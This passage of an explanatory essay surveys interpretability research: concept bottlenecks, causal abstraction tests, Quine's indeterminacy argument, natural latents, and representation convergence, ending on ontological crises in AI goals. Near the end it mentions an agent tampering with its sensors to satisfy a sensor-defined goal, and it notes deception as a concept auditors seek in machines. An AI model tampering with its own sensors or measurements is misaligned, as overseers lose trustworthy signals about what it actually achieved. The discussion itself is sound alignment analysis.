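sign s(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign [s(q₁, d) × s(q₂, d)]

Three arrows in a plane at 120 degrees to one another are an example of frustration. Two represent known concepts and the third a hidden one, and each pair has a similarity of −0.5. Both known concepts oppose the hidden one, and the product of their similarities to it is 0.25, which suggests that they should go together, yet they oppose each other. Such arrows can exist, so frustration is a conflict with people's expectations of their concepts, not a logical contradiction.

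Ordinary angles did not reveal frustration in the researchers' tests, so they trained an ordinary network on the same task and gave more weight to directions that affect its answer. They averaged this effect over inputs near the network's decision boundary, multiplying each input's effect by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a yes. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. In simulations of the traveller's problem, average frustration was 0.198 on a round Earth and 0.126 on a flat one. The difference was statistically clear, but the flat Earth should have had no frustration, so a user can't tell from a single score whether a concept is missing.

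They then added the missing concept in two real tasks. For sarcastic headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other, and the missing concept was intensity, which rises with both. For telling gulls from terns, the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the concept reduced frustration between the two known concepts, but the reduction was barely significant (p = 0.0488). Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 80.5% on headlines and from 63.9% to 75.5% on birds, but neither gain was significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers had chosen the third concept because they knew it conflicted with the others. The experiments support the idea that a missing concept distorts the known ones, but don't show that the method can find a concept nobody has thought of.

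### Taking the concepts from the network first

A vocabulary drawn up in advance may also include concepts that the data can't show. Language models asked for concepts to diagnose skin lesions from images suggested "warm to the touch". De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a paper from MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, therefore start from what a trained network already represents:

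1. A sparse autoencoder extracts dictionary entries from the network's activations.
2. The multimodal model GPT-4.1 sees images that do and don't activate each entry, and gives the entry a name.
3. GPT-4.1 marks whether the named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images.
4. A bottleneck learns to predict those labels and derives the answer from its predictions.

The third step exists because an entry's name is only a guess about what the entry detects. Training a new score on the labels ties the score to the name rather than the entry.

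To keep explanations short, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts account for at least 95% of a decision. If the contributions are 3, 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the largest four make up 4.9 of 5, so the count is four. They set the average count to five. VietNamNet describes this as a maximum of five, but a single prediction can use more. These are the accuracies at that setting:

| Task | Opaque network | New method | Best earlier bottleneck tested |
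|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.67% | 73.70% | 69.12% |
| Skin lesions | 79.37% | 72.75% | 64.55% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 76.15% | 72.18% | 62.20% |

The method beats the earlier bottlenecks but trails the opaque network on all three tasks. Some of its accuracy may still come from leakage. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words, accuracy fell if decisions used an average of three to five concepts. If they used an average of ten or more, random words did about as well as the real concepts. GPT-4.1's labels could also contain the kind of systematic errors that Schmalwasser and colleagues describe, and there are no true labels to check them against.

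*AnyBottle* (2026) builds its vocabulary one concept at a time. Each round adds the concept that best explains where the bottleneck's output still differs from an opaque network's. Easy inputs then need only the first few concepts, while hard ones use more. The paper reports accuracy close to the opaque network's on six image and two text datasets, with fewer concepts than comparable methods.

### What a human vocabulary gains and loses

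Making a model reason through human concepts can also make it rely less on accidental patterns in its training data. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the jointly trained bottleneck model misidentified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training and was hard to predict from the background alone.

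How much accuracy a network loses depends on how much of the task the concept list covers. The loss is small for arthritis, where the concepts largely define the grade. For birds or skin lesions, a network may use distinctions that the list lacks. The designer can leave these out, which lowers accuracy but keeps the explanation complete, or add a side channel, which preserves accuracy and at least makes clear that part of the decision is unexplained. Leakage is worse than either, because it makes an incomplete explanation look complete.

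A bottleneck may also explain the wrong model, because it replaces the original classifier with a newly trained one, as Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*. If a hospital already uses an opaque network, an explanation from its bottleneck version may not be the reason for the original's diagnoses. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues instead fix a set of named concepts and look for directions that reconstruct the unchanged network's activations from them. This keeps the deployed model but doesn't force it to base its decisions on the named concepts.

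## Causal tests of a claimed translation

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether a network uses the information it finds. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One of its neurons always equals x + y, but the neuron's outgoing weights are zero, so it has no effect on the answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, made this point with a small network that contained unused information, and proposed using interventions rather than probes to test whether a network uses the information it contains.

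### Intervening on a network and on a model of it

The test starts with a simple model of what the network might be doing. For the adding network, the model could first compute S = x + y and then output S + z. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define exactly when such a model describes a network correctly. The definition needs two maps:

- τ translates a complete state of the network, meaning all its activations, into values for x, y, z, S and the output.
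- ω translates an intervention on the network, such as overwriting certain activations, into an intervention on the model, such as setting S to 9.

For every intervention i that ω covers, the two must satisfy

τ(network after i) = model after ω(i)

One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the model. Both procedures must end in the same state. Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability with an equation of the same form, but theirs compares only inputs and outputs, while this test also covers changes made in between.

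Researchers mostly use a version called *constructive* abstraction, in which each variable of the model has its own group of neurons and its value depends only on that group. The groups can't overlap, though some neurons may belong to none of them. Every value in the model must also correspond to some state of the network, so the model can't include variables that have no counterpart in the network.

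### Swapping a 9 into the sum

An *interchange intervention* overwrites an activation with one that the same network produced for a different input. Take 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 4, 5, 6 as the source:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activation at the location that supposedly holds S. For this input, S is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the network on the base, for which it normally answers 6. When it reaches that location, overwrite the activation with the recorded one.
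3. Make the same swap in the model, which now computes 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Compare the answers. The network passes if it also gives 12.

Passing once proves little. In this example each source number is 3 more than the corresponding base number, so swapping any two of them gives 12. A network that first added y and z would pass too if someone mistook the location of that sum for S. Changing the source to 4, 5, 9 separates the cases:

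| What the location holds | Answer with source 4, 5, 6 | Answer with source 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y, as claimed | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

If x, y and z are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network passes the test for every pair, and also passes the matching tests for the location of z, the model is a constructive abstraction of the network. The location tested for x + y then holds that sum in a form the network uses to get its answer. Activations there may still correlate with z, but that correlation doesn't affect the result. A failure rules out only this model at this location, so the network may still compute x + y somewhere else.

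Real networks seldom pass every time, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes. The usual score is therefore *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs for which the network and the model give the same answer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this score to measure faithfulness. The score needs a baseline because some swaps should change nothing. In the digit example, base and source have the same x + y in 6.7% of pairs, so a location that has no effect on the output still scores 6.7%. With yes-or-no answers, such a location can score far higher. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues gave special attention to pairs for which the swap should change the answer. They also looked for the largest set of inputs within which every pair passes, which shows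 where an explanation holds rather than how often.

The researchers applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Every baker eats food" follows from "Every baker eats bread", because bread is food. Their proposed model of this reasoning has a variable for how the two object phrases are related. If a network uses that variable, replacing its value with the one from a pair where "food" and "bread" are swapped should change the answer. The language model BERT, which got 88% of the sentence pairs right, matched the proposed model on a significant share of 1,000 examples. An older type of network that got 46% right matched it on far fewer. Probes found information about the object phrases at nearly every location they examined in BERT, but interventions showed that only a few affected the answer in the expected way.

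A variable can share its neurons with other variables. Suppose one neuron holds 2S + z, another holds S + 2z, and the next layer outputs a third of their total. The base gives (9, 9) and the source gives (24, 21). Swapping the first neuron alone produces 11, and swapping the second alone produces 10. But S and z can each be recovered as a weighted sum of the two neurons. Replacing S with 9, keeping z at 3 and converting back gives (21, 15), for which the network outputs 12. *Distributed alignment search*, the method of the 2023 paper on finding alignments, uses training to find such a conversion. This makes the test much more widely applicable, but raises the question of how complicated a conversion to allow.

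### When the map does the computing

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the conversion to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without a restriction of this kind, the test is almost uninformative, because nearly any network that solves a task matches nearly any algorithm for it.

For example, suppose the adding network computes y + z first, but someone claims it computes x + y first. If the activation for 1, 2, 3 differs from the activation for every other input, a complicated enough map can identify the input and label part of the activation "3", for 1 + 2. The experimenter replaces this label with 9, the value of x + y for the source input. The map must now convert "9, with everything else as for 1, 2, 3" back into an activation. No real input produces that combination, so the map can assign it any unused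 activation that makes the network output 12, the expected answer. The network then passes the test even though it never adds x and y.

The theorem has five assumptions:

- *Countable inputs.* One could number all possible inputs in a list, as one can with finite texts or digital images.
- *No lost inputs.* Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
- *Reachable answers.* In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
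- *Enough room.* The algorithm's variables can each have a neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- *A solved task.* The network gives the right answer for every input.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task passes every interchange intervention on the network, given a suitable map. Sutter and colleagues argue that large language models nearly meet the second and third assumptions in practice, though there are known exceptions. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so they also tested whether training can find one.

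In one experiment, a small network saw four items and had to say whether the first pair and the last pair were either both matching or both mismatched. The algorithm under test checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, the score fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the two comparisons are available in linear form only in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, and the apparent difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. Another algorithm, which copies the first item before computing the answer, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the network does seem to retain the first item.

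The language model results are harder to dismiss. The task is to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm under test has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The researchers tried to match this algorithm to Pythia models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learn the task, yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. An untrained model can't be using the algorithm, because it can't do the task. The match must have come from the map, which had been trained on the algorithm's answers.

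### 45,702 explanations of one network

Spurious matches can also have sources other than complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation.

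They first looked for circuits that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as "and" and "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

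Many of these explanations contradict each other about what happens inside the network. For example, a network can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". When both inputs are 1, both parts of the first formula ("a or b" and "a and b") are true, while both parts of the second are false. Other explanations describe the same algorithm but place it in different neurons, which matters less to someone who only wants to know which concepts the network uses.

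XOR has only four inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added, so an explanation can be tested on few distinct cases. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the reduction was not significant beyond four gates. Large models have many neurons and also perform many tasks, and nobody knows which has the larger effect on the number of explanations. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

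### Simpler maps and new inputs

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, which their theorem doesn't cover. In the largest Pythia model they tested, the score with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the score with a powerful non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start of training. A score is better evidence about the model if it is low before the model has learned anything and high afterwards.

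However, a linear map will miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, and an experiment limited to linear maps can't show that networks store concepts linearly, because it assumes they do. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may supply part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues recommend them where there is independent reason to expect linear storage. Without such a reason, researchers have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they never settled how to do that in the earlier debate about how powerful a probe may be. They can at least run the same search on an untrained copy of the network to see how much of a score the map can produce by itself.

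Restricting the maps does little to narrow down the XOR results. Méloux and colleagues used simple maps that matched variables directly to groups of neurons, and still found 159 perfect matches. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much either, because several can be equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. The map in the proof amounts to a lookup table, which must contain every input in advance. Sutter and colleagues' maps scored almost perfectly on new sentences that reused the training names, but when they trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, it scored low. Holding back random examples is therefore too weak a test. The new inputs should differ in some way that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right,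 as names shouldn't here.

This requirement is the best protection against a map that has memorised its answers. It can't be used to choose between two explanations of the XOR network that both pass on all four inputs, because there are no other inputs to test.

### Treating equivalent explanations as one

If several explanations survive every test, researchers can stop looking for a single correct one. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They also suggest stricter standards, such as requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out.

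Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a paper from March, instead group explanations together. They count two as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they estimate equivalence from samples, without having to say what either explanation is:

1. Take two models and make variants of each by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour in question. The explanation of that behaviour should stay the same.
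2. Compare a variant's activations with those of another variant of the same model and with those of the other model. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error.
3. Repeat this many times, and let p be the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer to its own sibling.
4. Compute the score 1 − |2p − 1|.

If both models work the same way, siblings should be closer only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If siblings are closer in 90% of comparisons, the score is 0.2.

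Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same solution scored high against each other. Different sorting methods averaged 0.43 against each other, while sorting and counting scored 0.01, so the method also captured degrees of similarity. On the task with Juana and Kristi, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. Earlier manual analysis had also found that the two families solve this task differently. If a small model and a large one are equivalent, researchers can study the small one and apply the explanation to both.

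This makes the lack of a unique explanation less of a problem, but it depends on the other replies. As Sun and Toneva acknowledge, Sutter's theorem makes all algorithms for a task equivalent if every possible map counts, so researchers still have to restrict the maps. Using the method also requires knowing which parts of a model don't matter, and there were 85 different answers to that for the XOR network. A high score shows that two models work alike, but not which human concepts describe either of them.

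How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what people want to know. Suppose an auditor asks whether a lending model uses an applicant's sex. If every explanation that passes the tests includes that variable, and changing it changes the model's decisions, the auditor doesn't need to choose among the explanations. If only some include it, the tests don't settle the question, much as the philosopher W. V. Quine thought a speaker's behaviour doesn't settle what her words mean.

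## Whether more than one translation fits

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate a language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker calls out "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Quine argued that this translation could never be the only right one:

1. The only evidence for what people mean is what they do or would do, above all which sentences they would accept or reject in which circumstances.
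2. More than one translation manual fits all of this evidence, and the manuals disagree. One translates "gavagai" as "rabbit", another as "undetached rabbit part".
3. Nothing beyond this evidence could make one manual right and the others wrong.
4. So there is no fact about which of them "gavagai" means.

Pointing doesn't help, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached rabbit part. The linguist could point to the ears and then to the tail and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. Because an ear is not a tail, a yes would rule out parts if the linguist is right to translate a word in the question as "same". But in the rival manual that word means "part of the same animal as", so yes is also the right answer if "gavagai" means an undetached rabbit part.

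Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that such adjustments cause trouble elsewhere. Suppose speakers say "white gavagai" only of rabbits that are white all over, never of a brown rabbit with a white foot. The rival manual then has to translate "white" as "part of a white animal", which is wrong for a white stone, so it needs one rule for animals and another for stones. Evans thought such a manual misdescribes how speakers build their sentences. Quine could reply that simplicity is only a convenience for the translator. That reply is weaker for machines, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a complicated enough map can itself supply the structure that researchers use it to look for.

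Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in physics either, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about electrons. Quine answered that both translation manuals would still fit even if all the facts of physics were settled. His answer assumes that nothing inside a speaker's head bears on what she means, which many philosophers deny. Restricting the evidence to behaviour is clearly too strict for neural networks, since researchers can read every weight and intervene on every activation. But this internal evidence can also fit more than one interpretation, as it did for the small XOR network.

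### Factors that unlabelled data cannot reveal

Rival translations also arise when a machine learns from data alone. Suppose two independent factors, size and brightness, determine what a photograph looks like, and a network that sees only photographs has to find variables that stand for them. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions, however many photographs there are. Two normally distributed factors are enough to show why:

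1. Let size z₁ and brightness z₂ be independent, each following the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2) / 2π.
2. The density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, so a rotation leaves it unchanged.
3. Rotating by 45 degrees gives u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same bell curve.
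4. Any process that produces photographs from z₁ and z₂ can produce the same ones from u₁ and u₂, by first rotating them back.

Both accounts assign the same probability to every photograph, so unlabelled photographs can't be used to tell them apart. Yet u₁ means something like "large and bright". In the name transfer game, turning the "size" knob would change both u₁ and u₂, so neither could be called "size". The proof extends to other continuous distributions by converting each factor to a normally distributed one, rotating, and converting back.

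A unique answer requires some information that treats the original axes differently from the diagonals. There are several kinds:

- *Interventions.* If someone enlarges an object, (z₁, z₂) might go from (1, 0) to (3, 0), while (u₁, u₂) goes from (0.7, −0.7) to (2.1, −2.1). If each intervention is known to change a single factor, only the first account fits. In 2020 Locatello and colleagues showed that pairs of photographs that share some of their factors can do the same work, even if nobody says which factors they share.
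- *Labels.* If people label the size of some objects, z₁ matches the labels, while u₁ has a correlation of only 0.71 with them.
- *Sparsity.* If most factors are absent from most inputs, the data no longer look the same from every angle. With two factors that seldom occur together, most points lie on the axes, and a rotation moves them onto the diagonals, where each point needs two numbers instead of one.

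Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, apply the sparsity assumption to neural networks. Under certain conditions, a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the hidden factors up to a linear map, which may include a rotation. A search for sparse codes can then undo the map and recover the factors themselves, but it does not label them. The conditions include that every factor matters for the classification and that the activations preserve all of them. To test linearity, they added a network's activations for a photograph of a dog and one of a cat. The sum resembled the activation for a photograph of both animals, and ten further examples supported the pattern. Adding the photographs' pixels did not have this effect.

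They also describe a 2012 experiment on word vectors that resembles Quine's case of rival translation manuals. Ordinary and sparse vectors predicted people's behaviour and brain scans about equally well. But in a test of whether people could make sense of the individual dimensions, the sparse vectors scored 92% and the ordinary ones 46%. Sparsity made the vectors easier to interpret but did not improve their predictions, so the predictions alone gave no reason to prefer the sparse ones. The splitting and absorption found in sparse autoencoders also show that favouring sparse codes does not reliably recover the concepts people expect.

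### The view that the world favours some concepts

An older view is that some concepts fit the structure of the world better than others. Plato compared good classification to carving an animal at its joints, and David Lewis argued that when several candidate meanings fit the way a word is used, the word refers to the most natural one. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has proposed a version called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It holds that most human concepts summarise whatever information about one part of the world is relevant to parts far away from it, and that many kinds of minds arrive at roughly the same summaries.

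*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* supports this by pointing out that children can learn a word from a few examples. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible yes-or-no concepts for million-bit pictures, and singling out one of them could take 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures. Children must therefore start with a far shorter list of candidates, and people can only understand one another if their lists are similar. Quine could accept all of this, since he thought people share an inborn sense of which things are alike. A shared list explains why everyone settles on "rabbit", but it doesn't explain why that translation would be correct.

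Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which two minds are certain to share a concept. A *latent* is a hidden variable in a model of the world. For two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, neither part carries any further information about the other.
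- *Redundancy.* Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine it, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in a distant one.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which mediates between the parts. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever his happens to be. To see this, let R be any variable that each part reveals and M any variable that mediates:

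1. By redundancy, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Fix M at some value m. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
3. Let p be the probability, given m, that R has the value r. The probability that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal r is p, because they are always equal, and p², because they are independent. So p = p², and p is either 0 or 1.
4. For each value of M, R therefore has only one possible value, so M determines R.

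Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it can be determined from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each latent is a function of the other.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately. Write H(R | M) for the uncertainty in bits about R for someone who knows M. Then

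H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

where ε_med is the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that remains once M is known. Small errors in the conditions therefore leave little uncertainty in the translation. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives the result in a few lines, and adds that the argument also works for individual descriptions, with the length of the shortest program that produces them in place of entropy. This may appeal to anyone who doubts that Alice's and Bob's private variables have a joint probability distribution at all.

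The theorem doesn't settle what "gavagai" refers to. "A rabbit is here" and "an undetached rabbit part is here" are always true together, so each is a function of the other, and they count as the same concept under the theorem. The theorem also doesn't exclude the rotation if both parts reveal size and brightness, because (z₁, z₂) is a function of (u₁, u₂) and vice versa. But two photographs of one object, taken in independently chosen light, share the object's size and not its brightness. If each photograph reveals the size, then size is a natural latent between them, while "large and bright" is not, because its value can differ between the photographs.

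### A coin and two batches of 1,000 flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is 0. Let R be the winner of the first batch. The first batch determines R, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips measure the bias to within about 0.03, so about 6% of the time the coin is too close to fair for the flips to show which side it favors, and R is then uncertain by about 1 bit. The bound is therefore 0.058 bits, or about 0.12 in the form Wentworth and Lorell use, which counts the larger redundancy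 error twice. Any latent that explains the dependence between Carol's batches almost determines R.

The exact bias is not quite a natural latent, because a batch reveals it only roughly. If the bias is 0.3, the estimate from 1,000 flips has a standard error of about 0.014, so it can't distinguish 0.300 from 0.301. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* claims only that a batch determines a die's bias "to reasonable precision". Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover but worse at mediating between batches. If Carol knows only that the coin favours heads, seeing 900 heads in the first batch still leads her to expect about 900 in the second.

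In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that some rounding always does well enough on both conditions, but one step was invalid. In August 2026 *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* presented a new proof, written with help from language models and checked in Lean. The proof starts from a latent that meets a looser redundancy condition, in which the second part adds little to what the first part reveals about the latent. If such a latent exists, so does one that the parts nearly determine, with total errors at most 1,771 times as large. Contributors soon reduced this factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is close to 2.

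For Carol's coin, a second batch improves the estimate of the bias by a factor of √2, or half a bit. Counting this in both directions gives a total error of about 1 bit. The theorem multiplies this to allow an error of 96 bits, but the number of heads in a batch carries at most 10 bits, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. If it only doubled the error, it might give a useful guarantee.

### Everyday concepts under the two conditions

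"Fish" meets one condition much better than the other. If X₁ is a photograph of an animal's head and X₂ one of its tail, either is usually enough to recognise a fish. But "fish" does not mediate between them, because even among fish, a shark's head predicts a shark's tail. The theorem still gives a translation in one direction, because any machine variable that mediates between heads and tails must nearly determine whether the animal is a fish. "Fish" doesn't determine the machine's variable, which also has to separate sharks from trout. The species mediates better, because heads and tails vary less within a species, but it can be harder to recognise from one part alone.

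"Honest" is hard to identify from behavior because other concepts can fit the same evidence. Someone who lies only when it benefits her may behave like an honest person on most days, so one day's conduct often doesn't reveal which she is. Observing her for longer would reveal more, but only if she sometimes had something to gain by lying. This is a problem for auditors, because deception is one of the concepts they most want to find in a machine.

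*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* reports a small numerical test on a classic data set of about 150 irises with four measurements each. A standard algorithm sorted the flowers into groups twice, from different starting points. Each set of labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, and the theory guaranteed that someone who knew one set would have at most 0.37 or 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the other, depending on which set they knew. The actual uncertainty was 0.22 bits. But the algorithm assumes that the measurements are independent within each group, so mediation held by design. Both runs also used the same four measurements, and the guarantee did not account for the difference between their predictions for new flowers. According to the post, such group labels are too simple to capture the meaning of most everyday words.

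A real network may also fail to meet the assumptions about Bob. It may predict differently from people, or have no single variable that mediates between the parts they choose. Even if it has one, the theorem guarantees only that a function from it to the human concept exists, and that function may be too complex to find or to use.

### Whether models converge

If the world favours certain concepts, networks trained separately should develop similar representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text.

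The main evidence came from captioned photographs. For each photograph, researchers found the ten others with the nearest activations in a vision model, and the ten captions nearest to its own caption in a language model. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those ten photographs. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as a sign that concepts converge in practice. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to.

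Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some scores rise with a network's size even when there is nothing to share. Wider networks can look more alike by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and found the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. They then rescaled the real score s to

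(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or to 0 if s is below τ. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4, but 0.49 if τ is 0.02.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One of their measures was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are, and named this weaker claim the *Aristotelian* hypothesis.

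Later work disputed what the overlap between neighbours shows. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used larger collections and found that the overlap falls sharply if the number of neighbours stays the same. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argued that models also share a more global structure, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

*From Plato to Aristotle*, published by Shi, Han and colleagues in October 2026, traced much of this disagreement to the measures. The ten photographs nearest to one of a trout may show assorted fish in a collection of 1,000, but in a collection of 100,000 they may all show trout from the same side, which a caption seldom mentions. A larger collection therefore tests agreement on finer details, and Shi and colleagues found that overlap stays much more stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection.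 They also found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the links add little to the neighbour test.

Shi and colleagues' criticism of Gröger and colleagues reopens the question of global convergence. Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match among many layers. In the LLaMA-1 models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between model size and CKA into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, the correction did not change the direction of the trend.

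Other results suggest that some of the similarity has little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so part of the resemblance comes from their shared design. CKA is sensitive to width, which makes the figures hard to interpret as amounts of shared knowledge, but they show that a high score needs to be compared with the score for untrained models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that concepts with related topics formed clear clusters in three of four models, while disguised synonyms did so in only one. This is better explained by the models having learned which words occur together than by their all having learned the same meanings.

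Even when separate networks really do converge, they could all have learned the same mistake, such as detecting water instead of fish. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that agreement between models doesn't establish what their representations are about, and suggests studying what the representations do in a task.

More than one translation could fit even if two spaces matched on every distance, because rotating a space doesn't change the distances within it. Two models could have identical distances while one stores size along a single neuron and the other stores it along a combination of neurons. A researcher could find the rotation by running the same inputs through both models, then use it to translate one model's activations into the other's. She would still need labels, interventions or an assumption such as sparsity to learn which direction represents size.

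## Carrying a concept over to a different model of the world

A rotation can match two networks only if both divide up the world in roughly the same way. In a thought experiment from AI alignment, engineers tell a machine to make as much diamond as it can. The machine's model of the world consists of atoms of various elements, so the engineers define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others in a repeating pattern. The machine then learns nuclear physics. Its new model has protons, neutrons and electrons, but no basic object called a carbon atom, so the goal no longer refers to anything in it.

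This calls for *ontology identification*. People state a goal or question in one ontology, but the system that has to act on it uses another, so someone has to find what in the second corresponds to the terms of the first. The obvious translation of "carbon atom" is "nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons", but "six protons and six neutrons" fits nearly as well, because about 99% of natural carbon nuclei have exactly six neutrons. The old definition didn't mention neutrons, so it can't settle which translation is right. A jeweller wouldn't care about a seventh neutron but might care about an eighth, because carbon nuclei with eight neutrons slowly decay into nitrogen. Even a definition that looked exact therefore has what Waismann called open texture.

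### From four cells to five

Peter de Blanc studied such cases in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. The goal is a *utility function* U, which gives each state of the world a number for how desirable it is. Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since the agent has these under any ontology. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world rather than sensor readings, and an agent with such a goal may tamper with its sensors.

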